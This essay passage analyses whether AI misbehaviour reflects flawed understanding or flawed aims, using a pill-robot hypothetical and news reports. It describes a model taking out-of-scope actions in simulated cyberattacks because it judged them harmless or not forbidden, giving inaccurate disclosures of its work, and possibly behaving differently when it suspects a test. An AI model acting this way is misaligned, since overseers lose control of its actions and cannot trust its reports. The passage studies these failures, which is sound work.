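The system seems to have become better at getting results without becoming better at respecting people's limits. The theorem by Richens and colleagues would suggest that, among agents with a wide range of goals, more capable agents have better world models. If that applies here, a better world model did not improve the system's alignment. But greater capability can also come from persistence or skill with tools, and the reports do not show that the system understood the world better than its predecessor.

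They also don't establish why it exceeded its scope. Suppose the pill robot gives the grandmother a second pill without the daughter's approval. It may not have understood that it needed approval, which would be a failure of its world model. Or it may have known and gone ahead because it was trying to finish the task, which would be a failure of its aim. The family would see the same empty compartment in both cases. The inaccurate disclosures are ambiguous too, since a model might lose track of what it had done, or represent it correctly and report something else. Telling these explanations apart is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

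The public evidence is thin. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

The evidence about the earlier GPT-6 Astra is more direct. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model in simulated cyberattacks. The institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, because it judged the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In those runs, the model represented the limit but did not follow it. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and noted that it might have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

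Even the model's excuses are hard to classify as failures of understanding or of values. "Nobody explicitly forbade it" could reflect a mistaken view of permission, which better concept alignment might correct. "It is harmless" could be a sincere prediction or a convenient excuse. A pill robot that gave the same reasons for a second pill might need a better understanding of consent, a stronger commitment to respecting it, or both. The family using the robot would need to know which before they could fix it, and they could not rely on the robot's own explanation.
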